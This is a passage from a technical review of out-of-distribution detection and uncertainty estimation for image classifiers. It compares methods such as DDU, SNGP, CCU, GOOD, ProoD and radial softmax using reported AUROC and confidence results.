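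Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits as familiar data and pictures of clothing as unfamiliar data. Softmax entropy gave an AUROC of 0.830, and feature density gave 0.999. In two older convolutional networks without residual connections or spectral normalisation, feature density reached only 0.714 and 0.890.

The next table shows AUROC for CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaged over 25 runs.

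| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| Density without spectral normalisation | 96.0% | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU, which uses one network, roughly matched the ensemble of five. SNGP's large advantage on house numbers disappeared in this comparison, which used a different metric and warning score. Spectral normalisation added little on CIFAR-10. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 0.781 to 0.831 but made no difference on house numbers. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that the residual connections may matter more, because they carry changes in the input through to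 the feature.

DDU was much less effective on ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set of unfamiliar photographs. With a ResNet-50, DDU's AUROC was 0.594, compared with 0.555 for the better of two scores from an ensemble of three networks and 0.507 for softmax entropy, all close to chance.

DDU does not lower the softmax confidence. Its networks use leaky ReLUs, which Hein and colleagues' theorem covers, so the softmax confidence can still be close to 1 far from the data. The engineer has to check the density first and ignore the softmax when the density is low.

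### Distance in pixels and distance in meaning

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that these constraints preserve the wrong kind of distance. Spectral normalisation limits changes in Euclidean distance, which for images depends on differences between pixel values. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 moves it a distance of 2.8. Turning six black pixels white moves it only 2.4, though they could form the bar that turns a thin 1 into a 7.

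If these methods work because they preserve pixel distance, a stronger constraint should give better uncertainty estimates. Postels and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with constraints of different strengths and tested them on rotated digits. They measured how well the uncertainty ranked correct predictions above wrong ones. The correlation between constraint strength and this measure was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP. It was 0.76 for their own method, which trains the features to reconstruct the image and so doesn't depend on a chosen distance.

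Liu and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, arguing that the upper bound stops the network from being too sensitive to meaningless changes in pixels, while the lower bound keeps it sensitive to meaningful ones. The bounds are also loose. At 0.28 and 3.1, they let training stretch the differences that matter for the classes up to 11 times as much as those that don't. As van Amersfoort and colleagues point out, engineers can also design the network to be insensitive to particular changes, and convolutional layers already do this for shifts in position.

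The features could come to reflect meaning in these ways, but the bounds don't guarantee it. A dog image whose pixel values are close to those of the training cat images may still have features close to theirs. The constraints protect better against far OOD inputs than near ones.

### Gradual changes in the input

Many real inputs fall somewhere between familiar and unfamiliar. A street scene becomes harder to interpret as rain gets heavier, and a useful warning should become stronger as the classifier makes more mistakes. Postels and colleagues tested for this with noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity, and with simulated drives in which the rain increased and the sun went down. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct predictions from wrong ones. In the last two columns, the networks classified each pixel of a street scene.

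| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street photographs | Simulated drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge | not tested |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

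DDU did worse than the ordinary softmax everywhere, and on the simulated drives it was worse than chance. Postels and colleagues conclude that distance or density in feature space is a poor guide to whether a prediction is correct, because features also contain information unrelated to correctness. They describe SNGP as the only one of these methods that consistently beat softmax entropy, although the two were practically tied on the simulated drives. Unlike DUQ and DDU, SNGP takes its uncertainty from predicted class probabilities.

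This test uses DDU's feature density to predict mistakes, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues use it to detect unfamiliar inputs and rely on the softmax to measure ambiguity among familiar ones. In their own tests, density separated corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones better than SNGP did. The two results are compatible, because a visibly corrupted image can still be easy to classify. DDU's density is a poor choice for an engineer who wants one number that tracks the risk of error.

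The criticism applies less to SNGP. The original paper by Liu and colleagues reports calibration on corrupted images as well as familiar data, although Postels and colleagues write that it was tested only on familiar data. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error was 9.0% for SNGP, 15.3% for an ordinary network and 8.7% for the ensemble of ten. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that simpler corrections to a trained network's probabilities, such as temperature scaling, improved calibration under mild corruption but could worsen it under severe shifts.

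### Later work

Several researchers have replaced one part of these methods and kept the rest. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces DUQ's feature extractor with a network that guarantees both distance bounds by construction, so it needs no gradient penalty. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) combines spectral normalisation and Gaussian feature densities with evidential deep learning, which Grefsrud and colleagues found unreliable far from the data.

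*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) takes features from an intermediate layer, reduces them to fewer dimensions, and fits the Gaussians to the result. This could help when the intermediate layer still contains a difference that the last layer has discarded. In the two-value example, an engineer would have to measure the density before the network drops $x_2$.

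The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still rates SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single network, because it detects unfamiliar inputs about as well as an ensemble with little more computation than one network needs. The survey lists as a limitation that SNGP covers many possible output weights but only one set of hidden layers, whereas an ensemble has several.

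## The case for adding a density model to the classifier

A separate density model fitted to the raw training inputs can use differences that a classifier's hidden layers discard. In the earlier example of a classifier that ignores $x_2$, the density model could assign an extremely low density to an input with $x_2=1000$.

Researchers who favour adding a density model also want a guarantee that the classifier will have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues' theorem shows that the softmax of a ReLU classifier cannot provide this guarantee, and no set of test images can cover every possible input. The researchers therefore limit the classifier's confidence with a density model, whose behaviour they can calculate for whole regions of inputs.

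### When unfamiliar images are more likely than familiar ones

The simplest plan is to fit a powerful density model to the training images and reject any input with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, which uses an invertible network to turn each image into a vector that should follow a Gaussian distribution. The image's density is the Gaussian density of that vector multiplied by a factor for how much the network stretches the space around the image.

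The table gives their results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of input values. Lower values mean more likely images.

| Training data | New familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore assigned a typical picture of a house number about $2^{3300}$ times the likelihood of a typical CIFAR-10 picture, even though it was trained on CIFAR-10. Two other types of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, had the same fault, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures.

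The stretching factor seemed to be responsible at first, but a version of Glow with the same factor for every image still preferred house numbers. For that version, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the average difference in log density between house numbers and CIFAR-10 as

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,a_1^2+6.5\,a_2^2+14.5\,a_3^2\right).$$

The three numbers, one for each colour channel, measure how much more the pixel values vary in CIFAR-10 than in the house numbers. The values $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ depend on the network's weights, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the Gaussian. Squares are never negative, so the approximation gives house numbers a higher likelihood whatever weights the network learns. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but those of the house numbers vary less, so the house numbers lie inside the CIFAR-10 distribution, where the density is higher.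 Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed that making images greyer raised their likelihood under the model.

In high dimensions, even a perfect density model can give higher density to inputs that look nothing like its training data. Suppose each of an input's 3,072 values is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is highest where every value is 0, but random draws are nearly always about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ away from that point. Inputs whose values have a variance of only 0.8 have an average log density that is 0.1 higher per value, or about 307 higher in total. An engineer could also flag unusually high densities, but an unfamiliar image may still have an ordinary density.

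Another response is to compare the model's density with that of a second model trained on different data. A Glow model trained on house numbers averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on new house numbers, against 2.389 for the CIFAR-10 model, so the comparison correctly favours the house-number model by about 1,000 bits per image on average. Ren and colleagues (2019) used comparisons of this kind in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It is hard to choose the second model's training data when nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

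### Mixing the classifier's answer with a uniform one

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, built a comparison of two densities into the classifier. In their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), $q_{\text{in}}(x)$ is the estimated density of familiar inputs and $q_{\text{out}}(x)$ that of outliers. If the ordinary softmax gives class $k$ a probability of $p_k^{\text{in}}(x)$, CCU's answer is

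$$p_k(x)=\frac{q_{\text{in}}(x)\,p_k^{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,q_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{q_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,q_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ represents how common unfamiliar inputs are relative to familiar ones, and Meinke and Hein set it to 1. The formula has the same form as the ideal output under Lee and colleagues' confidence loss. In outlier training the network must learn this output, while CCU calculates it from explicit densities, which are defined even for inputs that occur in neither dataset.

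Suppose a ten-class digit classifier is 99% sure that an image is a 7.

| Familiar density to outlier density | CCU's probability for the 7 |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | $(100\times0.99+0.1)/101=98.1\%$ |
| 1 to 1 | $(0.99+0.1)/2=54.5\%$ |
| 1 to 100 | $(0.01\times0.99+0.1)/1.01=10.9\%$ |

The order of the classes never changes, so mixing doesn't affect which class the network predicts.

Each density is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps. CCU uses 100 bumps for familiar images and 100 for outliers, which come from 80 Million Tiny Images. Gaussian mixtures model images much worse than Glow does, but Meinke and Hein can control how the mixtures behave far from the data. They measure distance after rescaling the inputs by the covariance of the training images, rather than using ordinary pixel distance.

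They train the classifier and both densities together by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\log p_y(x)+\log q(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)+\log q(x)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $q(x)$ is the combined density of familiar inputs and outliers. The terms with $p$ reward correct answers on familiar images and uniform answers on outliers. The terms with $q$ make the mixtures fit the images. Without the $q$ terms and the mixing, this would be ordinary outlier exposure.

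### Why the confidence falls with distance

Since $p_k^{\text{in}}$ is at most 1, CCU's formula implies

$$p_k(x)\le\frac1K\left(1+\frac{K-1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{q_{\text{in}}(x)}{q_{\text{out}}(x)}\right).$$

It remains to show that the density ratio tends to zero. Take one bump for each density, with the same centre, and let $\sigma$ be the width of the familiar bump and $\theta$ that of the outlier bump. For an input with $D$ values at distance $d$ from the centre, the ratio is

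$$\frac{q_{\text{in}}}{q_{\text{out}}}=\left(\frac{\theta}{\sigma}\right)^{D}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2}\Big(\frac1{\sigma^2}-\frac1{\theta^2}\Big)\right).$$

If $\theta$ is larger than $\sigma$, the exponent falls with the square of the distance $d$, and the ratio goes to zero. Bumps with different centres add a term to the exponent that grows only in proportion to $d$, so the squared term still dominates at large distances. With finitely many bumps, the proof can use the smallest margin among them. Meinke and Hein keep every outlier bump at least twice as wide as the widest familiar one during training, so the condition always holds.

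For any chosen $\varepsilon$, their theorem gives an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class gets a probability above $(1+\varepsilon)/K$. The bound holds in every direction and for any classifier that supplies $p_k^{\text{in}}$. The Bayesian extension with infinitely many ReLU units also provides a guarantee far from the training data, so a density model is not the only way to get one.

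A calculation with the single-bump formula shows where such a guarantee might begin. Let $D=3072$, $\sigma=1$ and $\theta=2$. Familiar inputs lie at a distance of about 55. The ratio falls from 100 to 1 at distance 75.27 to 1 to 100 at distance 75.44, so the confidence drops from 98% to 11% over that short interval. At shorter distances, the classifier keeps practically all of its confidence. An unfamiliar image at distance 50 gets an even higher ratio than a typical familiar one, as the house numbers did under Glow. CCU's mixtures are more complex, with many centres, but the example shows how a formula can guarantee low confidence far away without lowering it nearby.

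### A bound for a whole ball of inputs

CCU also limits the confidence for every input within a distance $R$ of a given image $x_0$. No input in this ball can be more than $R$ closer to a familiar centre than $x_0$ is, or more than $R$ farther from an outlier centre. Putting these extreme distances into the two mixtures gives an upper limit $b$ on the density ratio, and therefore

$$\max_{d(x,x_0)\le R}p_k(x)\le\frac1K\cdot\frac{1+Kb/\lambda}{1+b/\lambda}.$$

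With ten classes and $\lambda=1$, limiting confidence to 11% requires $b$ to be at most $1/89$. For each training set, Meinke and Hein used this to look for the largest ball around each of 200 random noise images in which CCU's confidence provably stays within 1.1 times the uniform probability. They then used an optimiser to search each ball for the image that made a classifier most confident, running 500 steps from each of 50 starting points.

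They counted a search as successful if it found an image with more confidence than the classifier's median on familiar images.

| Training data | Success, ordinary network | Success, outlier exposure | Success, ACET | Success, CCU | Test error, ordinary | Test error, CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| SVHN | 100% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
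| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 3.5% | 0% | 23.3% | 25.9% |

Outlier exposure failed everywhere, while ACET, which searches for confident errors during training, did nearly as well as CCU. The test favours CCU, because CCU's guarantee determined which balls to search. Meinke and Hein say CCU loses no accuracy, but its error on CIFAR-100 rose by 2.6 percentage points.

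The balls contained no training or test images, so low confidence inside them was appropriate. But CCU also gave almost uniform predictions, with confidence below 11%, on 5.3% of the familiar CIFAR-10 test images.

### Certifying the neighbourhood of an unfamiliar photograph

CCU's bound gives useful guarantees for noise, but an engineer may be more concerned about a photograph of a chimpanzee that someone has altered slightly to make a CIFAR-10 classifier confident. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) found that CCU's bounds are uninformative, even around noise, when every pixel can change by a small amount $\epsilon$. This is because CCU certifies ellipsoidal regions, and an ellipsoid large enough to contain all the allowed changes is too large for the bound to be informative.

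Their method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), has no density model. It calculates the worst case for the classifier itself with interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. Suppose a unit computes ReLU$(2x_1-3x_2+1)$, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its highest possible output combines the highest $x_1$ with the lowest $x_2$, giving 1.9, and its lowest is 0.9. Repeating this through all the layers gives an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on every gap $f_k-f_l$ between class scores, with $u_{kk}=0$, and

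$$p_k\le\frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes, if no gap can exceed 1, the confidence can't exceed 23.2%.

The intervals can be much too wide because the calculation assumes that each unit can reach its extremes independently of the others. If two units both equal $x$, their difference is always zero, but the intervals allow it to be nonzero. The error tends to accumulate over layers, so GOOD uses fairly shallow networks and trains them to make these limits small on outliers.

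For CIFAR-10, requiring low confidence limits around every outlier was harmful because the web collection contained pictures of familiar classes. A version called GOOD80 therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of outliers with the lowest limits, and an ordinary penalty to the rest. Its confidence on the chimpanzee picture is certified to stay at or below 22.7% under any change of up to 0.01 per pixel.

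Bitterwolf and colleagues measure the guarantee over a dataset with a guaranteed AUROC, which they calculate by setting each unfamiliar image's confidence to its certified upper limit. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, GOOD80 had an AUROC of 0.856 on unaltered images and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.423. Applying the penalty to all outliers raised the guaranteed AUROC to 0.542 but lowered the AUROC on unaltered images to 0.700.

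GOOD80 was 90.1% accurate on CIFAR-10, the same as an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The design limits accuracy, since a deeper ordinary network reached 95.0% in later tests. On house numbers, accuracy was 96.3% and the guarantee was much stronger, with a guaranteed AUROC of 0.981 against CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Certifying a small separate network

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, removed the restriction on the classifier. Their method, ProoD, trains a small second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $\pi(x)$ that an input is familiar. The combined answer is

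$$p_k(x)=\pi(x)\,p_k^{\text{in}}(x)+\frac{1-\pi(x)}{K}.$$

Liu and colleagues derived the same formula by solving for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. CCU also uses it, with $\pi=q_{\text{in}}/(q_{\text{in}}+\lambda q_{\text{out}})$, but calculates this probability from two estimated densities, while ProoD learns it directly.

Whatever the classifier does, the confidence can't exceed

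$$\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\pi(x).$$

If interval bounds show that the discriminator's output $\pi$ stays below 20% around a photograph, the combined confidence for a ten-class classifier can't exceed 28% there. Only the discriminator needs certifying, so the classifier can be any depth. The discriminator's training penalises its worst-case output around outliers, but not around familiar images. The discriminator is then fixed, and the classifier is trained with outlier exposure on the combined prediction.

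ProoD also guarantees low confidence far from the data, by nearly the reverse of the mechanism that makes ReLU classifiers overconfident there. The discriminator's score $g(x)$ determines $\pi(x)=1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$, and Meinke and colleagues force all the discriminator's output-layer weights to be negative. Far enough along any ray, the last hidden activations change linearly. ReLU activations can't be negative, so each must stay constant or grow. If at least one grows, the negative weights make $g$ fall without limit, so $\pi$ tends to zero and every class probability tends to $1/K$.

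The theorem does not cover directions in which no activation grows. Meinke and colleagues searched for 100 directions that would keep $\pi$ high, but $\pi$ fell to zero in all of them. CCU's guarantee does not depend on any activation growing.

The next table shows their tests on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images and changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. They retrained ACET and GOOD80 for the comparison. The AUROC under attack uses the most confident image an optimiser found near each unfamiliar one, so the true worst case lies between the last two columns.

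| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| ACET | 93.4% | 0.993 | 0.046 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD kept the accuracy of an ordinary network and gave a better guarantee than GOOD80 on this dataset, though GOOD80 withstood the actual attacks better. ACET's result illustrates the value of a certificate, which covers every allowed change, while a stronger attack may succeed where an earlier one failed. Bitterwolf and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.880 for ACET under attack, with a different network and outlier collection, but Meinke and colleagues report that its training is inconsistent and sometimes produces almost no robustness.

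The guarantees were still weak on harder tasks. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.197 for house numbers and 0.173 for CIFAR-10. With a classifier for larger photographs of nine groups of animals, which was 97.3% accurate, it was 0.575 for flowers. Meinke and colleagues found that no current method, including theirs, could give a useful guarantee for the share of altered unfamiliar images accepted at the 95% threshold.

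"Almost free" refers to accuracy, not training time. On one graphics card, the CIFAR discriminator took about 16 hours to train, compared with a little over four for the classifier. An engineer who already has a classifier trained with outlier exposure can add the discriminator without retraining the classifier. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, this lowered the guaranteed AUROC only from 0.461 to 0.447.

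### Checking the predicted class

A separate model can also check the classifier's answer without changing the classifier's confidence. *Deep Verifier Networks* (Che et al., 2019) trains a conditional generative model to estimate how likely an input is for a given class. If the classifier labels a picture of a horse as a 7, the model can estimate how likely that picture would be among handwritten sevens.

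In principle, this check can also expose some errors on familiar inputs. If the classifier labels a clear 3 as a 7, the image is likely as a digit but unlikely as a 7, so a density model that ignores the class would miss the error. However, the score still comes from a generative model, and conditioning on a class does not by itself prevent that model from assigning a high density to a simple unfamiliar picture, as Glow did with house numbers. The check also provides no certified limit on the classifier's confidence.

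### Whether the guarantees help with similar-looking inputs

A guarantee about inputs far from the training data does not necessarily affect confidence on unfamiliar photographs close to it. In Meinke and Hein's tests on unaltered images, CCU added little to outlier exposure on such photographs, as the AUROC values in the table show.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | Outlier exposure | CCU |
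|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.892 | 0.958 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.953 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.788 | 0.935 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.786 | 0.816 | 0.802 |

CCU did slightly worse than outlier exposure on all three near datasets. Both methods trained on the same outliers, so the gains over an ordinary network probably come from those outliers rather than the densities.

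Certificates for small neighbourhoods apply closer to the data, but they only limit how far someone can raise the confidence on a given unfamiliar picture by changing its pixels slightly. If the discriminator already mistakes a picture of a wolf for a familiar dog, the certified limit for that picture will be too high to give any protection.

GOOD's result on handwritten letters is the best evidence that this training can help with near inputs. A digit classifier trained with the worst-case penalty on all outliers, none of them letters, had an average confidence of 27.1% on letters and 98.4% on digits. An ordinary network averaged 91.5% on letters, and one trained with outlier exposure averaged 87.9%. The AUROC for GOOD was 0.990 on unaltered letters, but the guaranteed AUROC for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel was only 0.033, which is almost no guarantee. Changes that large can turn some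 letters into digits, so a strong guarantee may not be desirable at that size.

Li and colleagues object that a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. ProoD's discriminator partly avoids this problem because it has to learn what separates all of those classes from the outlier collection. It still depends on that collection, however. With CIFAR-100 images as the unfamiliar inputs, ProoD's ordinary AUROC was 0.898, slightly below the 0.911 of outlier exposure alone.

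DDU and the more recent *Probabilistic Skip Connections* (2025) instead estimate density from the classifier's features. CCU's far-away theorem doesn't automatically apply to these methods, because an input far from the training data in pixel space can still have features similar to those of the training data.

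## Whether an output-layer change can match the deeper changes

A new output function takes a few lines of code, far less work than a certified discriminator or a distance-preserving network. If the output function lowered confidence as much, few engineers would need the deeper changes. Vagel tested radial softmax, which favours the class whose score is closest to zero, on images. He used mostly the same datasets, network designs and metrics as Hein and colleagues, who had tested CEDA and ACET, their two methods for training a network on noise images. The two studies trained their networks separately, so the comparison is indirect, but both include ordinary softmax networks as a baseline.

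### Radial softmax beside CEDA and ACET

Both studies trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and a residual network on each of the other datasets. Each cell below gives the average confidence (MMC) on the unfamiliar images, followed by the AUROC. The clothing pictures come from FashionMNIST and the classrooms from LSUN.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax, Vagel | Radial softmax | Softmax, Hein and colleagues | CEDA | ACET |
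|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters | 81.8%, 0.889 | 82.0%, 0.890 | 82.1%, 0.883 | 78.7%, 0.895 | 75.2%, 0.912 |
| MNIST | Clothing | 69.0%, 0.968 | 68.0%, 0.975 | 65.4%, 0.972 | 37.3%, 0.994 | 23.9%, 0.998 |
| SVHN | Classrooms | 72.8%, 0.938 | 66.3%, 0.951 | 72.2%, 0.945 | 36.4%, 0.984 | 14.8%, 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 74.3%, 0.887 | 75.0%, 0.869 | 80.0%, 0.850 | 32.7%, 0.978 | 26.3%, 0.981 |
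| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 76.7%, 0.885 | 74.6%, 0.845 | 76.4%, 0.856 | 76.1%, 0.850 | 76.4%, 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 73.5%, 0.878 | 68.7%, 0.888 | 73.8%, 0.872 | 73.5%, 0.864 | 74.5%, 0.858 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 57.1%, 0.701 | 45.5%, 0.755 | 57.0%, 0.710 | 29.0%, 0.874 | 23.4%, 0.912 |

On classroom images, radial softmax lowered the house-number classifier's average confidence by 6.5 percentage points, CEDA by 35.8 and ACET by 57.4. The contrast was even greater for the CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers, where radial softmax raised the share of images accepted at the 95% threshold (FPR@95) from 68.3% to 73.2%, while ACET cut it from 78.3% to 11.8%.

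CEDA and ACET lost this advantage when the familiar and unfamiliar images were both varied photographs. ACET did not change the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on CIFAR-100 pictures and slightly raised it on pictures of classrooms. Hein and colleagues attribute such cases to the similar structure of the images. Radial softmax did better than ACET on classrooms, with FPR@95 falling from 67.4% to 61.0%.

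Like CEDA and ACET, radial softmax had little effect on accuracy. It changed the test error by −0.01 percentage points on MNIST, −0.09 on SVHN, +0.29 on CIFAR-10 and +0.78 on CIFAR-100. The largest increases for CEDA and ACET were also on CIFAR-100, at 0.77 and 0.27 points.

Radial softmax also lowered confidence on familiar CIFAR-100 pictures, from 74.8% to 70.1%. Confidence on unfamiliar CIFAR-10 pictures fell only slightly more, by 6.2 points. The classifier became less confident in general but no better at telling the two datasets apart, with the AUROC going from 0.715 to 0.713.

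### How far to trust the differences

Vagel averaged five runs for each network but did not report how much the runs varied. The two sets of softmax baselines have AUROCs that differ by up to 0.037, which gives a rough idea of how much results can differ for reasons unrelated to the method. Only two of radial softmax's twelve AUROC changes are larger than that. One is a gain of 0.054, for the CIFAR-100 classifier on house numbers, and the other is a loss of 0.040, for the CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100.

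Even that loss is doubtful, because Vagel's softmax baseline may have been unusually good on this pair. Its AUROC was 0.885, against 0.856 for Hein and colleagues' baseline. FPR@95 barely changed, from 71.2% to 70.9%.

The results for the house-number classifier are more convincing. On all three unfamiliar datasets, radial softmax lowered average confidence by about six points and FPR@95 by six to eight, and the two studies' baselines agree closely. The improvement is probably real, although the three results come from the same five networks and so are weaker evidence than three independent results. Vagel says in the abstract that radial softmax mitigates overconfidence "in almost all cases", but later in the thesis acknowledges that it did not improve results much on image datasets.

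The gains originally reported for CEDA and ACET are far larger than the differences between baselines, but *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* later retrained both methods and did not reproduce most of those gains. It used LeNet for MNIST and ResNet-18 for the other datasets. The next table shows average confidence over the twelve pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets that all three studies used.

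| Method | Study | Softmax baseline | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial softmax | Vagel | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| CEDA | Hein and colleagues | 68.1% | 49.6% |
| ACET | Hein and colleagues | 68.1% | 43.2% |
| CEDA | 2026 retest | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| ACET | 2026 retest | 67.2% | 59.8% |

ACET lowered average confidence by 25 points in the original study but by only 7.4 in the retest. CEDA's reduction was also smaller in the retest, at 3.0 points, compared with 4.2 for radial softmax. When the CIFAR-10 classifier was tested on house numbers, ACET lowered confidence from 80.0% to 26.3% in the original study but only from 84.2% to 82.2% in the retest. The researchers who ran the retest were promoting a rival method, but the discrepancy is so large that it is still hard to say how far ACET is ahead of radial softmax.

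Their own method also trains on outliers. It encodes the training images as short vectors, blends pairs of vectors that point in very different directions, and decodes the blends into ambiguous pictures. Training on these pictures lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on CIFAR-100 from 86.0% to 64.8%. Radial softmax, CEDA and ACET had all achieved little on this pair of datasets in the earlier studies. However, the test error rose from 5.8% to 7.5%, and the classifier still accepted 63.4% of the CIFAR-100 pictures at the 95% threshold.

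### Whether the hidden layers are to blame

Vagel suggests that deep networks learn overconfidence in their many hidden ReLU layers, so a new output function can do little about it. But radial softmax had a larger effect on the deeper of the two networks. It changed average confidence by at most one point in LeNet, which has two convolutional layers and was tested on MNIST, and by as much as 11.6 points in the residual network, which has 19. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because the datasets also differed. Vagel also trained the hidden layers together with radial softmax, so the output function could influence what they learned.

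The suggestion is more plausible as a claim about the scores the hidden layers lead to. In a ten-class network with the settings from the earlier digit example ($e^{c_i}=89$ and $e^{b_i}=0.1$), the confidence is about 75% if one score is 3.5 and the other nine are far from zero. If the hidden layers give an image of a house number the features of a cat, the cat score will be close to zero and radial softmax will give high confidence. CEDA and ACET keep the softmax and change the weights that produce the scores, and in the original study this often worked much better.

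However, unlike radial softmax, CEDA and ACET also had noise images to learn from, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of changing the hidden layers from the benefit of the extra examples. A fairer test would train a radial softmax network with the same noise images and the same penalty for confidence. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on plant diseases, includes both an extra output class trained on unfamiliar examples and outlier exposure, which leaves the output layer unchanged. It treats the extra class as a kind of upper bound, because the engineer must know and label the unfamiliar inputs in advance.

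The fault could also lie in the output layer. In the two-class test on eight crescents, radial softmax learned to give one class 99% of the probability far from the data. Vagel does not report the learned values of $b$ for the image networks, so the same thing may have happened there.

Replacing every layer doesn't always prevent this kind of error. In *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025) stacked several layers of radial units, which respond only near learned centres. Their first version learned centres for all but one class. It mapped that class to a vector of zeros and recognised it with a centre placed at zero near the end of the network. Inputs far from the data were also mapped to zeros, so the network confidently assigned them to the same class.

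Khanna and colleagues' repair makes a weak response carry through the network by multiplying the responses in each layer by a factor based on the strongest response so far. If that response is 0.01 in the first layer, the factor for the second layer is 0.0105, which makes it hard for the input to regain a high confidence. A four-layer network of this kind was over 97.5% accurate on MNIST and had an AUROC of 0.95 on clothing. Vagel's ordinary LeNet did better, with 99.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.968, but it has the advantage of convolutional layers, which Khanna and colleagues' design did not yet include.

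### Far from the data and on real images

Far from the data, the radial softmax output function falls back on its learned class proportions along almost every ray, while networks trained with ACET still become certain. If those proportions are right, radial softmax therefore fixes the problem in Hein and colleagues' theorem more completely than their training method, ACET, does.

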